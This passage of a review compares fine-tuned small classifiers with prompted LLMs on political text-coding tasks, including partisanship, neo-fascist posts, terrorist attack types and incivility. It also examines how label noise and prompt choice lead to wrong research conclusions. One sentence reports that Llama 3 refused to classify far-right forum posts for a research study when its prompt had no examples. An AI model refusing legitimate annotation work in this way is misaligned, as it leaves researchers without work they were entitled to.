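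Some prompts also gave the LLMs less help than their names imply. The codebook for hyperpartisan news lists features such as emotional vocabulary, partisan sources and "us versus them" language, but the codebook for political leaning only repeats the short definitions of left, centre and right from another prompt, with no rules or borderline cases. All three LLMs did worse with it than with the plain prompt, but because it adds so little, this is weak evidence that codebooks fail on this task. The reasoning prompt for harmful tweets, as printed, also contains a misspelled label.

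The same sign of trouble appears in an earlier and widely cited comparison by Martin Bucher and Marco Martini, *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models*. They fine-tuned five small models and prompted GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on four tasks. These are the best macro-F1 scores, in percent:

| Task | Fine-tuned | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Tone of New York Times coverage of the economy | 90 | 84 |
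| Stance on Brett Kavanaugh's nomination | 93 | 57 |
| Anger in German-language political texts | 85 | 18 |
| Nationalist parties' opposition to the EU | 82 | 26 |

The three LLMs classified anger correctly only 15 to 20% of the time, although the only labels were "Angry" and "Non-Angry". Reversing their answers would give 80 to 85% accuracy, not far below the fine-tuned models' 87 to 89%. GPT-4 seems unlikely to have mistaken calm speeches for angry ones four times out of five.

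The wording of the prompts probably explains part of the other two large gaps. The prompt for the Kavanaugh tweets never mentions Kavanaugh. It asks for the "attitudinal stance towards the given text" and offers labels that end in "towards" with no object. The prompt for the EU texts asks how strongly they support leaving the EU. But 83% of those texts belong to a middle category that the human coders defined as criticism of EU policies or demands for reform, and a party can want reform without wanting to leave. The small models could learn the coders' meaning from examples, whereas the LLMs had only the misleading label.

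The newspaper task is therefore the fairest of the four, and the fine-tuned models led by six points on it. That advantage is real but much smaller than the paper's title and its other three results suggest.

The LLMs in both studies are also old or small by the standards of late 2026. Maggini and colleagues left out closed models because of cost and reproducibility, and their hardware couldn't run larger open ones. Their results show that a good encoder usually beats a prompted LLM of up to about 12 billion parameters, but not how it would compare with a 2026 frontier model.

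### Politics or house style

A model fine-tuned on news may learn to recognise an article's publisher instead of its political leaning. The Qbias articles come from AllSides, which also supplied Feng and colleagues' outlet ratings, so an article's label probably reflects its publisher more than its argument.

Suppose 40 outlets supply 500 articles each, and a developer sets aside a random fifth of the articles for testing. Nearly every outlet will appear in both the training and test sets. A model can recognise an outlet by its stock phrases, the way it introduces politicians or the subjects it covers most, and then give the outlet's usual label. It could get a near-perfect score this way without learning anything about politics, but these cues would not help it label articles from a 41st outlet.

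Maggini and colleagues don't say whether the same outlets appear in both their training and test sets. The two parts of Qbias have 17,403 and 4,351 articles, almost exactly 80% and 20%, which looks like a random split. If the split was random, most of the larger outlets must be in both parts.

A prompted LLM cannot learn this shortcut. Given a report about a storm from a right-leaning newspaper, it may reasonably answer "centre" and be marked wrong. Some of the gap between prompted and fine-tuned models may therefore reflect how well each can predict the publisher. This ability might also explain why fine-tuned LLMs beat encoders on this task, since LLMs are trained on far more of the web and may already have learned how particular outlets write. Nobody has tested that explanation on these data.

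This shortcut matters because anyone who only wants an outlet's rating can look it up. A classifier is useful for outlets that nobody has rated, or for finding a slanted article in a usually balanced newspaper, and a random split does not test either use.

The same doubt applies to the fake-news scores. Two of the fine-tuned LLMs correctly classified 97.6% of the Portuguese stories without being able to check facts. Wording rarely shows that reliably whether an event happened, so the true and fake stories probably differ in other ways, such as the kind of site that published them. An LLM might also remember the events, which date from 2016 to 2018, but XLM-RoBERTa scored 95.7 and is much less likely to have relied on memory. Maggini and colleagues acknowledge that linguistic clues aren't enough to identify fake news and that some of their datasets are out of date.

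Direct evidence about new material is mixed. Barbieri and colleagues' RoBERTa did far worse on hateful tweets from another period, and Steffen and colleagues' BERT-like model did worse than GPT-3.5 on new sources.

*State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result for a small classifier that identifies the genre of web pages, such as news, opinion or promotion. Although it was fine-tuned only on English and Slovenian pages, it also did better than most prompted LLMs on Croatian and Macedonian ones. The test sets had only 80 pages per language, and their compilers had removed the harder cases. The result shows that a small model can apply categories it has learned to a related language, but not whether it could keep identifying "hyperpartisan" content from one election to the next.

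A better test of the news classifiers would keep whole outlets out of the training data, or train on earlier years and test on later ones. The hyperpartisan headlines could be split by year, since they cover 2014 to 2023.

The small models may be politically biased despite their higher scores. Maggini and colleagues don't report separate error rates for left-wing and right-wing articles, and Feng and colleagues' partisan versions of RoBERTa had similar overall scores but made different errors depending on the outlet.

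### How many labels are enough

In *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024) measured how many labelled examples a small model needs before it overtakes a prompted LLM. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on samples ranging from ten examples to the full dataset and repeated each experiment 100 times. The prompted models included GPT-4o mini, two Llama models and Mistral 7B.

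They report an average break-even point of about 100 labels. The average hides very large differences between tasks, which are clearer when the best fine-tuned model meets the best prompted one:

| Task | Labels needed to beat a prompt without examples | After allowing for variance | Labels needed to beat a prompt with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this sentence positive? | 350 | 900 | 9,000 |
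| Do these sentences mean the same? | 350 | 500 | 375 |
| Is this sentence grammatical? | 350 | 700 | 500 |
| Does this passage answer the question with yes? | 4,250 | 6,000 | 5,000 |
| Topic of a news item (4 classes) | 40 | 60 | 300 |
| Type of question (6 classes) | 30 | 50 | 250 |
| Request to a voice assistant (7 classes) | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Topic of an encyclopedia entry (14 classes) | 40 | 40 | 50 |

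For prompts without examples, the simple mean of these eight break-even points is 680 and the median is 195. A labelling budget based only on the figure of 100 would be too small for all four yes-or-no tasks.

The column on variance accounts for chance differences between runs. Two small models trained on different random samples of 100 posts can perform quite differently, and so can one LLM given different examples. Pecher and colleagues therefore also looked for the number of labels at which a below-average run of the small model still beats an above-average run of the LLM, subtracting one standard deviation from the small model's average score and adding one to the LLM's. If the small model averages 82 with a standard deviation of 4, and the LLM averages 80 with a standard deviation of 1, the small model is ahead on average, but the adjusted scores are 78 and 81, so it needs more labels.

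Allowing for variance typically doubled or tripled the number of labels needed. The small models never met this stricter standard against models prompted with examples on three of the eight tasks, even with the full dataset. A developer who trains a model only once may get a good score because of a lucky sample.

None of the eight tasks involves a contested category. Classifying text as "hateful" or "antisemitic" is usually a yes-or-no decision, so the first four rows of the table are the better guide, and they suggest at least several hundred labelled examples. A project with an unusual definition might need fewer, because what the LLM has learned about the category in general would be less useful. Disagreement among annotators raises the number needed, since a model needs more examples to find a pattern in inconsistent labels.

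Rare categories need even more training data. If 5% of posts carry the label, 350 random posts contain only 17 or 18 examples, which is very little to learn from. Searching for likely posts finds more examples but can fill the data with posts that share a few telltale words. This happened in Jikeli and colleagues' dataset, where over a third of the antisemitic tweets contained the same slur.

Bucher and Martini give a similar estimate from their four political tasks. They trained RoBERTa-large on 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 examples and found that most of the improvement came by 200 to 500. They also point out that a prompted LLM needs human labels too, to measure how well it works. A team that has labelled 300 posts to test an LLM could label a few hundred more and train a small model for comparison.

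An intermediate option is to fine-tune an LLM. In Pecher and colleagues' tests, LLMs trained on as few as ten labelled examples performed almost as well as those trained on the full dataset, and small encoders sometimes needed thousands of labels to match them. Qwen's drop on the hyperpartisan articles shows that this doesn't always work.

### Neo-fascist posts: a narrow win for prompting

On posts from two far-right forums, a prompted LLM slightly outperformed the small models. For *FASCIST-O-METER*, Garrido Veliz, Semmann and colleagues had crowdworkers judge whether 1,000 posts from Iron March and Stormfront contained neo-fascist ideas. To count as neo-fascist, a post had to fit a general definition and contain at least one typical talking point. These range from glorifying a nation's past to contempt for taxes and public institutions, which many people who aren't neo-fascists share. Three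 people labelled each post, and 611 posts were classed as neo-fascist.

The team trained small models on 800 posts and tested all the models on 100. GPT-4o mini, with examples in its prompt, had an F1 of 86.8. The best small model, a BERT that other researchers had already fine-tuned to find homophobic posts, had an F1 of 83.9. If about 60 of the 100 test posts were neo-fascist, GPT-4o mini found three or four more of them than the BERT did and raised about the same number of false alarms. A different sample of 100 posts could easily have reversed their ranking.

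All of these scores overstate performance, because most of the posts belong to one class. A program that flagged every post would have an F1 of about 76. The labels are also unreliable. Garrido Veliz and colleagues say their main difficulty was low agreement between annotators, and they found mislabelled posts when they examined the models' errors.

The LLMs tended to flag too much. Gemma 2, with examples in its prompt, found 97% of the neo-fascist posts, but 26% of the posts it flagged weren't neo-fascist according to the gold labels. Llama 3 refused to classify the posts when its prompt contained no examples. Fine-tuning on the 800 posts lowered Gemma's F1 from 83.7 to 79.7 and Llama 3's from 79.5 to 68.0. The comparison with the small models was not quite fair to the fine-tuned LLMs, because the team searched for the best training settings for the small models but used the default settings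 for the LLMs.

### Parliamentary speeches and web pages in South Slavic languages

Stronger LLMs outranked small fine-tuned models in the South Slavic study. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues compared nine prompted LLMs with small models already fine-tuned for each task, which they ranked together as a tenth entry. The 14 test sets were in English, Croatian, Serbian, Bosnian, Slovenian and Macedonian. GPT-5 had an average rank of 2.29, GPT-4o 2.36 and the small models 3.21. The other seven LLMs ranked below the small models.

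The ranking depended on the task. Most of the LLMs matched or beat a small model trained on 13,000 labelled sentences at classifying the tone of parliamentary speeches. The small models beat most of the LLMs at classifying the topic of news articles and speeches and the genre of web pages. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues argue that an LLM can classify tone from a short description because almost everyone has a similar idea of what "positive" and "negative" mean. The 22 policy topics, they argue, follow the conventions of a particular research project, which a model learns best from examples.

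This explanation is plausible and would favour fine-tuning for contested categories, whose boundaries someone has to set. But the LLMs may also have done well on tone because they had seen the test sentences and their labels during training. Those were the only test sentences in the study that were publicly available.

The small models were clearly faster. On parliamentary topics, the fine-tuned model took 0.02 seconds per speech, most of the LLMs took 0.6 to 1.4 seconds, and GPT-5 took 5.5 seconds. At those rates, processing a million speeches one at a time would take under six hours with the small model and about 64 days with GPT-5. Sending many requests at once would reduce the total time but not the cost.

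The small models also always returned a valid label, because they can only output labels from the list they were trained on. Most of the LLMs returned a label outside the list in fewer than 1% of cases. The weakest, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, did so for 8% of the news articles.

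## Political science coding tasks: conflict reports and a 34-task benchmark

Conflict researchers turn news reports into data by recording what kind of event each report describes. People argue about whether an attack was terrorism, but seldom about whether it was a bombing or a kidnapping. Event types are therefore useful for studying what pretraining text and fine-tuning contribute when the labels are less disputed.

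### A small model pretrained on conflict reports

ConfliBERT is an encoder with the same design as the smaller version of BERT and 110 million parameters. Hu, Hosseini and colleagues (2022, *ConfliBERT*) pretrained it on 33.7 GB of text about politics and violence, or about 7 billion words. Most of the text came from news agencies, and the rest from Wikipedia, the United Nations, human rights groups and the US State Department. To pick conflict stories out of general news, the team used the websites' own tags and two lists of word patterns, one for relevant stories and one for irrelevant ones. The second list included phrases about shots at goal, because sports reports also use words like "attack" and "defeat".

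Pretraining worked as it does for BERT. One version started from BERT's weights, and another was trained from scratch with its own vocabulary. That vocabulary includes "separatists" as a single word, while BERT's splits it into four fragments.

The team fine-tuned BERT and both versions of ConfliBERT on 18 tasks, and ConfliBERT's lead was often small. On attack types from the Global Terrorism Database (GTD), a public record of more than 200,000 incidents, ConfliBERT's macro-F1 was 83.8 and BERT's was 83.6 when both learned from 2,825 labelled examples. With only 88 examples, ConfliBERT scored 69 and BERT 55, so the special pretraining helped mainly when labelled examples were scarce.

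A corpus chosen for its subject can still be one-sided. US outlets supplied about 14 of the 21 GB of mainstream news, and the State Department supplied almost half of the expert documents. Hu and colleagues describe the expert documents as objective records from non-partisan observers, though they also write that one political actor's "rebels" are another's "freedom fighters". Their description is hard to accept for one government's reports on terrorism.

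### A general encoder on the same attacks

General encoders are now trained on far more text than when ConfliBERT appeared. In *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, Meher (2026) examined whether specialized pretraining still helps. He fine-tuned ModernBERT on 170,623 GTD attacks from before 2017 and tested it on 37,709 later ones. The resulting model, Confli-mBERT, was 75.46% accurate, compared with 79.34% for ConfliBERT. An attack can have more than one of nine types, and a prediction counts as correct only if it is right about all nine.

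| Attack type | Share of labels | ConfliBERT F1 | Confli-mBERT F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing | 35.9% | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Armed assault | 25.5% | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Unknown | 10.6% | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Attack on a facility | 10.3% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Kidnapping | 8.7% | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Assassination | 7.4% | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Unarmed assault | 0.8% | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Barricade with hostages | 0.6% | 0.49 | 0.24 |
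| Hijacking | 0.4% | 0.70 | 0.37 |

Meher concludes that the gap lies almost entirely in the three rarest event types, which together make up under 2% of the labels. The two models' F1 scores do differ most on those types, but assassination is a clear exception. Confli-mBERT found 483 fewer assassinations than ConfliBERT, but only 191 fewer events of the three rare types combined.

He also reports that ConfliBERT has the higher AUC for all nine types, but that comparison looks faulty. Confli-mBERT caught 40 of 154 hijackings and raised very few false alarms. An AUC calculated from its yes-or-no answers alone would be 0.63, the figure reported. ConfliBERT's AUC seems to be calculated from its probabilities, which usually gives a higher number.

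The four-point accuracy gap is easier to trust, though pretraining may not explain all of it. Meher took ConfliBERT's results from earlier work instead of training both models under the same conditions, and he gave rare types far more weight when he trained Confli-mBERT.

If the gap is real, training on a corpus about the right subject worked slightly better than training on a general one roughly 200 times its size. That fits the advice of Bender and colleagues to choose training text deliberately, though the benefit is small for most common event types, which have plenty of labelled examples. The scores are little help in judging political bias, because both studies break them down by type of event, not by country or perpetrator. A model could recognise bombings equally well everywhere and still be more likely to label one side's killings as assassinations.

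### Prompted models and the "Unknown" label

Meher also gave 2,000 of the test attacks to six prompted LLMs. The table shows five of them beside the fine-tuned models, including ConflLlama, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on the GTD. The last column averages the published scores for the eight types other than "Unknown".

| Model | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Macro-F1 without "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
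| ConfliBERT, fine-tuned | 79.7% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Confli-mBERT, fine-tuned | 75.8% | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ConflLlama, fine-tuned | 72.9% | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 65.9% | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted | 61.0% | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, prompted | 56.5% | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion), prompted | 31.3% | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion), prompted | 31.1% | 0.22 | 0.22 |

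Every fine-tuned model was more accurate than every prompted one. But much of the gap between Gemini and Confli-mBERT comes from a single label. GTD coders choose "Unknown" when a report doesn't establish the type of attack, and a model can learn from examples how much information they required. Gemini's F1 on this label was 0.07. In the full test set, about 11% of attacks have the label, and Confli-mBERT recognised 57% of them. If Gemini recognised hardly any, "Unknown" explains about six points of the ten-point accuracy gap.

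Without that label, Gemini has the higher macro-F1 of the two. It also has the best score of any model on hijackings and barricades, but the sample contains only 8 attacks of one type and 12 of the other.

The results for Llama and Gemma are suspiciously poor. Bombings make up more than a third of the attacks, so always answering "bombing" would probably have beaten both models. Neither had an F1 above 0.55 even on bombings, which reports usually describe in plain words, so the models may have had trouble with the answer format.

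The prompt may explain part of the gap. It required probabilities that add up to 1, although an attack can have several types. One worked example gave a hotel siege probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. If Meher applied the 0.5 threshold that he used for the fine-tuned models, such an answer would assign no type. But at most 8% of attacks in the full test set have more than one type, so this requirement can't explain most of the gap. Another example gave "assassination" a probability of 0.4 for gunmen who fired on civilians in a market, which seems likely to mislead a model about that category.

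### Early claims that LLMs beat human coders

Two earlier papers did much to popularise the case for large models. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli reported in 2023 that ChatGPT labelled text more accurately than crowdworkers. Petter Törnberg went further in 2024 with *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers*, in which GPT-4 identified US politicians' parties from single messages.

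Party membership is a matter of record, so Törnberg's task has an unusually reliable answer key. For the same reason, it is weak evidence about contested categories. A politician's party is a fact that the experts in the study had to guess, and that a model can infer from slogans, topics or a partly memorized message. Whether a message is uncivil depends on a standard that somebody has to choose, so experts who label incivility help to define the category.

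Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* that agreement with human labels doesn't show whether a model is applying the codebook's rule or one it learned in training.

Puschmann and Meyer (2026) write in *Gaging LLMs’ strengths and weaknesses in political content analysis* that there is no consensus yet on which options give the best results in political communication research.

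### Thirty-four tasks and nine prompted models

*Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (Hilbig, 2026) is the broadest recent test of prompting. Hilbig ran nine LLMs on 34 political science tasks, most of them with 500 texts each. Four of the models were commercial, and the other five ran on a MacBook with 32 GB of memory. He reports the F1 of the "yes" label for yes-or-no tasks and the macro-F1 for most others.

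| Model | Where it ran | Mean F1 over 34 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 0.668 |
| gpt-5.5 | OpenAI | 0.660 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Laptop | 0.648 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 0.647 |
| gpt-5.4-nano | OpenAI | 0.632 |

The difference between Claude and gpt-5.5 could be due to chance. Gemma 4 31B, which runs on a laptop, came within 0.02 of the best score, but it is still an LLM, with almost 300 times as many parameters as ConfliBERT. The best laptop model matched or beat the best commercial one on 9 of the 34 tasks. Commercial models had their clearest lead, about 0.05, on tasks with long codebooks and many labels.

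The choice of task mattered far more than the choice of model. These are the best scores on some of the tasks:

| Task | Best F1 | Accuracy of that model |
|---|---|---|
| Form of protest (7 classes) | 0.965 | 97.2% |
| Stance on Brett Kavanaugh | 0.954 | 95.2% |
| Is the tweet about content moderation? | 0.950 | 95.4% |
| Toxicity in Spanish protest tweets | 0.894 | 89.2% |
| Incivility in political tweets (Theocharis data) | 0.682 | 81.2% |
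| Impoliteness in political tweets | 0.631 | 79.4% |
| Incivility in political tweets (Rheault data) | 0.607 | 88.6% |
| Stance on content moderation | 0.568 | 64.8% |
| Incivility in tweets by members of Congress | 0.563 | 84.8% |
| Type of US protest event (4 classes) | 0.499 | 61.0% |
| Populist rhetoric in Italian manifestos | 0.455 | 90.4% |

LLMs may do well on clear categories and badly on disputed ones. Two tasks from Gilardi and colleagues support this. The best model almost always recognised tweets about content moderation but often disagreed with the human coders about what position a tweet took. Hilbig used the original instructions for both tasks, so a badly rewritten definition doesn't explain the disagreement.

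But the pattern has exceptions. People dispute what counts as toxic, yet the best score on the Spanish tweets was 0.894. No model reached 0.5 when sorting US protests into types such as "rally" and "march", though these categories are hardly controversial politically. They overlap in ordinary language, so the score may depend less on whether people argue about a category than on whether the coders' definitions match common usage.

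### How much of the gap is label noise

F1 also makes rare categories look worse. On the tweets by members of Congress, Claude agreed with the gold labels in 84.8% of cases but had an F1 of only 0.563. Its published scores imply about 49 correct flags and 76 errors among 500 tweets, with about 64 errors of one kind (false positives or false negatives) and 12 of the other. The scores don't show whether Claude flagged too many tweets or too few.

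A perfect classifier could get a similar F1 if the gold labels were moderately noisy. Suppose 60 of 500 tweets are truly uncivil and the coders label 10% of each group wrongly. They miss 6 uncivil tweets and mark 44 civil ones as uncivil, so 98 tweets are labeled uncivil. A classifier that finds exactly the 60 uncivil tweets matches the gold label on 54 of them. Its F1 is 2 × 54 / (60 + 98), or 0.68, which equals the best score on any of the incivility tasks.

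The same 10% labeling error rate lowers the score less when a category is common. If 250 of the 500 tweets were uncivil, a perfect classifier would score 0.90. Label noise of this size could therefore explain much of the gap between the incivility tasks and the clear ones, but this calculation doesn't prove that it does.

Short prompts are another likely cause. Hilbig wrote short prompts for all the incivility tasks, based on codebooks or public descriptions, while human coders often have longer instructions and training. Models may sometimes appear to judge poorly because the prompt left out a rule. To separate these causes, independent coders would have to relabel some of the tweets on which models and gold labels disagree.

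### Fine-tuned scores on similar data

Hilbig did not test any fine-tuned models. Earlier work provides scores on three of the same topics or databases, though the texts and measures differ:

| Data | Best prompted score in Hilbig | Fine-tuned scores | Main differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTD attack types | 0.62 | ConfliBERT 0.71, Confli-mBERT 0.58 (Meher) | 500 texts with one label each, against 2,000 that may have several |
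| Stance on Kavanaugh | 0.95 | 0.93 (Bucher and Martini) | F1 of one label, against macro-F1 |
| Stance towards five targets (SemEval) | 0.77 | RoBERTa 0.68 (Barbieri and colleagues) | Macro-F1 over three labels, against an average of two |

On tweets about Kavanaugh, Bucher and Martini's prompted models scored no more than 0.57, with a prompt that never mentioned him. In Hilbig's test, gpt-5.5 scored 0.95. Newer models account for some of that improvement, but the result confirms that the fine-tuned models' 36-point lead in the earlier study did not show how well prompting can work.

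On SemEval, gpt-5.5 also scored higher than the fine-tuned RoBERTa, which dates from 2020. On the GTD, a specialised small model kept its lead, but an ordinary one did not. Differences of a few points mean little here because the choice of texts can change a score by more than that. ConfliBERT had a macro-F1 of 0.71 on Meher's sample and 0.84 on the GTD texts that Hu and colleagues selected, which were longer than 40 words and had one label each.

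Many of the test texts are public, so they may also have been in the LLMs' training data, which Hilbig acknowledges he can't rule out. The newest of the nine models are from the first half of 2026, and stronger ones have since appeared. These may do better on long codebooks, but they can't score much higher where the gold labels are the problem.

### Learning the coders' habits

Fine-tuning can raise a score by teaching a model to apply the codebook or by teaching it to imitate the coders, including their mistakes. To try to distinguish these effects, Mishra and colleagues kept the label names but attached each definition to a different name, so that the definition of a rally might appear under "march". A model that followed the written codebook would change its answers to match.

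Mistral 7B rarely did. These are the percentages of its answers that matched each scheme, averaged over ten rearrangements:

| Data | Followed the new definitions | Kept the original labels | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | 10.8 | 55.8 | 33.5 |
| Political violence in Pakistan | 12.9 | 20.9 | 66.2 |
| Party manifestos | 3.2 | 30.3 | 66.5 |

The team then fine-tuned Mistral and Llama 3.1 8B on each dataset. Agreement with the original labels rose in all six cases, by 5 to 29 points, even though the prompt still contained the rearranged definitions. Adherence to those definitions rose clearly in only one case, by 2 points.

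The test is artificial, because a sensible human coder who saw the definition of a rally under "march" might suspect a misprint. The models are also small for LLMs, and larger ones may follow the definitions more closely. Still, the result fits Meher's finding about "Unknown". Fine-tuned models do well partly because they learn how a particular group of coders used a label, regardless of the codebook's definition. This is an advantage if the coders applied the intended definition well, but otherwise a higher score means the model reproduces their errors more faithfully.

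An LLM can also learn from the coders' labels without fine-tuning. For each new report from Pakistan, Mishra and colleagues put the 20 most similar reports from the training data in the prompt, along with their labels. This raised weighted F1 from 0.55 to 0.77 for Mistral and from 0.70 to 0.81 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Much of the gain came from the retrieved reports' labels. On the two datasets where retrieval helped most, choosing the most common label among the retrieved texts, with no LLM, achieved 74 to 93% of the improvement.

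Labelling examples also requires researchers to define their categories. Halterman and Keith warn that someone who prompts an LLM to find protests may never have to define "protest", because they don't get the clarifying questions that human annotators would ask.

### What labelling costs

For many projects, the strongest argument for prompting is that human labels are expensive. *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding* (American Journal of Political Science, 2026) compares LLMs with the Manifesto Project, which spent decades and millions of dollars coding party programmes. It estimates that one researcher could now do a similar analysis in days for "hundreds, not millions of dollars". On decentralisation, the LLMs' scores differed from expert judgements. The article attributes this to manifestos leaving out unpopular positions, which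 experts may know about anyway.

Meher argues the opposite. Fine-tuning Confli-mBERT took about four hours on one graphics processor and cost $5 to $15. Labelling all 170,623 training attacks once with an LLM would cost $17 to $85, depending on the model, and developing a prompt usually takes several runs.

That comparison leaves out the cost of the human labels, which the GTD project had already paid for. Buying 170,623 labels at the rate Hakimi and colleagues paid, roughly 8 cents per comment, would cost about $14,000. Most projects need far fewer, since a small model often outperforms a prompted one after training on a few hundred or a few thousand examples. But even 1,000 labels would cost more than Meher's fine-tuning run.

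The balance changes when the collection is large. Hilbig's figures imply these costs for a million short texts, if prices and speeds stay the same:

| Model | Cost or running time for a million texts |
|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | About $4,300 |
| gpt-5.4-nano | About $240 |
| Gemma 4 31B on a laptop | About 40 days |
| Confli-mBERT on a laptop | About 2.5 hours |

The last row uses the speed that Meher measured on GTD reports, so it is only roughly comparable to the other rows. Putting several texts into each prompt makes LLMs cheaper or faster, but when Hilbig gave gpt-5.5 ten US protest reports at a time, 68% of its answers were unusable.

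Prompted models also need some human labels for testing. Hilbig recommends hand-labelling 100 to 300 texts and trying several models on them before coding a full collection. At Hakimi and colleagues' rate, the labelling would cost $8 to $25, which is little to spend to avoid choosing a model that gets the category wrong.

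## Thirty-seven social science tasks: when label errors change the conclusion

A classifier that scores well can still lead a researcher to the wrong conclusion. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this happens. About 31% of conclusions were wrong with the best LLMs they tested, and about half with the smallest.

### Testing each hypothesis twice

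The team collected 37 text-labelling tasks from 21 datasets, covering categories such as stance, hate speech, ideology and framing (which aspect of an issue a text emphasises). They gave the texts to 16 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and to OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, using five to seven prompts per task. The models produced 13 million labels.

They then formed 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts. One was that British Conservative manifestos contain a larger share of economically right-wing sentences than Labour manifestos. They tested each hypothesis once with the human labels and once with an LLM's labels, and compared the conclusions. A difference counted as real if it was statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

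The LLM's labels can lead to four kinds of error. In these invented examples, the percentages are the shares of right-wing sentences in 1,000 Conservative and 1,000 Labour sentences:

| Error | Human labels | LLM labels | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type I | 41% and 40% | 46% and 38% | The LLM finds a difference that isn't there |
| Type II | 55% and 40% | 49% and 47% | The LLM misses a real difference |
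| Type S (sign) | 55% and 40% | 42% and 50% | The LLM reverses the difference |
| Type M (magnitude) | 55% and 40% | 60% and 30% | The LLM doubles the difference |

Type I errors can occur only when the human labels show no difference, and Type II and Type S errors only when they show one. Baumann and colleagues therefore calculated the overall risk by averaging the error rates in these two situations, leaving out Type M errors.

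| Source of labels | Overall risk | Type I | Type II | Type S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 50.3% | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 36.6% | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 31.6% | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4o | 31.2% | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% |
| Random labels | 52.6% | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% |

The smallest Llama did barely better than random labels. GPT-4o did much better overall, but it produced false differences three times as often as random labels did. Even when GPT-4o's labels showed a real difference in the right direction, the estimated size was within 10% of the human estimate in only 2.7% of cases.

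The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from about 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models on ideology, factuality and framing. Törnberg's task of identifying US politicians' parties from their tweets had one of the highest risks, so label errors can lead to a wrong conclusion even when the category is undisputed.

The 31% figure does not mean that a third of published findings based on LLM labels are wrong. More than half of the hypotheses came from automatic splits, for instance by keyword, text length or chance, rather than from information such as the author's party. A result also counted as wrong if it only moved from just below the significance threshold to just above it. The error rate was highest near the threshold, at close to 70%, but remained substantial far from it.

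### How a 92% accurate classifier invents a difference

An accurate classifier can still produce a misleading comparison if its errors are more common in one group. Suppose two parties post 1,000 tweets each, and 20% of each party's tweets are uncivil. A classifier finds all the uncivil tweets but wrongly flags 5% of Party A's civil tweets and 15% of Party B's. Only 160 of its 2,000 labels are wrong, so its accuracy is 92%. But the measured incivility rates are 24% for Party A and 32% for Party B, a highly statistically significant difference.

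Errors that are equally common in both groups instead make a real difference look smaller, so a small study could miss it. Zephyr's errors, for example, would make a doubling of hate speech look like a smaller increase.

*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) adds that different LLMs generally have different error patterns, so the result also depends on the researcher's choice of model. In Baumann and colleagues' tests, a higher F1 usually went with a lower risk of a wrong conclusion, but the correlation ranged from −0.46 to almost zero depending on the task. In one task that used a collection of essays, some combinations of model and prompt had an F1 of 93% and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

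### What the study says about small models

The "smaller" models in this study were prompted LLMs. All 18 models were instruction-tuned, but the team fine-tuned none of them for a specific task and tested no encoders such as BERT or RoBERTa. The 50% risk for models of about 1 billion parameters is therefore a reason not to prompt very small LLMs, but it is not evidence for or against small fine-tuned classifiers.

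Baumann and colleagues expect the same risks with any trained classifier, but note that prompting gives researchers more ways to go wrong because each rewording creates a new classifier within seconds. Where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one in 94.4% of cases. With only the seven best models, this could still happen in about 70% of cases. Researchers could search for such a combination deliberately or pick one by accident.

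In a chapter of *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) compared five newer LLMs, including GPT-5.5 and Gemma 4, with a fine-tuned RoBERTa on three political datasets. They tested each LLM with and without examples in the prompt, for a total of ten set-ups.

The first dataset contains tweets by members of the US Congress. According to the human labels, Republicans' tweets were less often uncivil than Democrats', after allowing for chamber and gender. Labels from all ten LLM set-ups gave the opposite result, and eight of the ten differences were statistically significant. RoBERTa's estimate closely matched the human one.

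Small models have less of an advantage on the other two datasets. In classifying whether newspaper articles convey a foreign threat, GPT-5.5 with examples came closest to the human estimate of the trend over time, and RoBERTa slightly overstated the trend. On negative campaign advertising, RoBERTa and the best LLMs all came close to the human estimate.

RoBERTa also had a large advantage on the tweets because it learned from nine tenths of the human labels before predicting the rest, while the LLMs saw at most a few examples. Its estimate would therefore have matched the coders' even if the coders had judged one party more leniently.

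### Separating shared bias from noise

If different LLMs made unrelated errors, a second model could expose the mistakes of the first. Stolwijk, Boukes and Trilling (2025) tested this in *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* by having four LLMs, each with five prompts, label 2,459 YouTube replies to satirical and ordinary news videos. The study reports results mainly for one category, whether a reply was "rational".

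Most combinations agreed with the human coders on about 85% of replies, which is little better than always choosing the more common of the two labels. The published scores imply that this label covers more than 80% of the replies.

Despite their similar accuracy scores, the models differed widely in how many replies they labeled rational. All but four of the combinations gave a share significantly different from the coders'. The human labels showed no significant link between satire and rational replies. In every combination's labels, replies to satire were more often rational, and in most, the link was significantly stronger than in the human labels.

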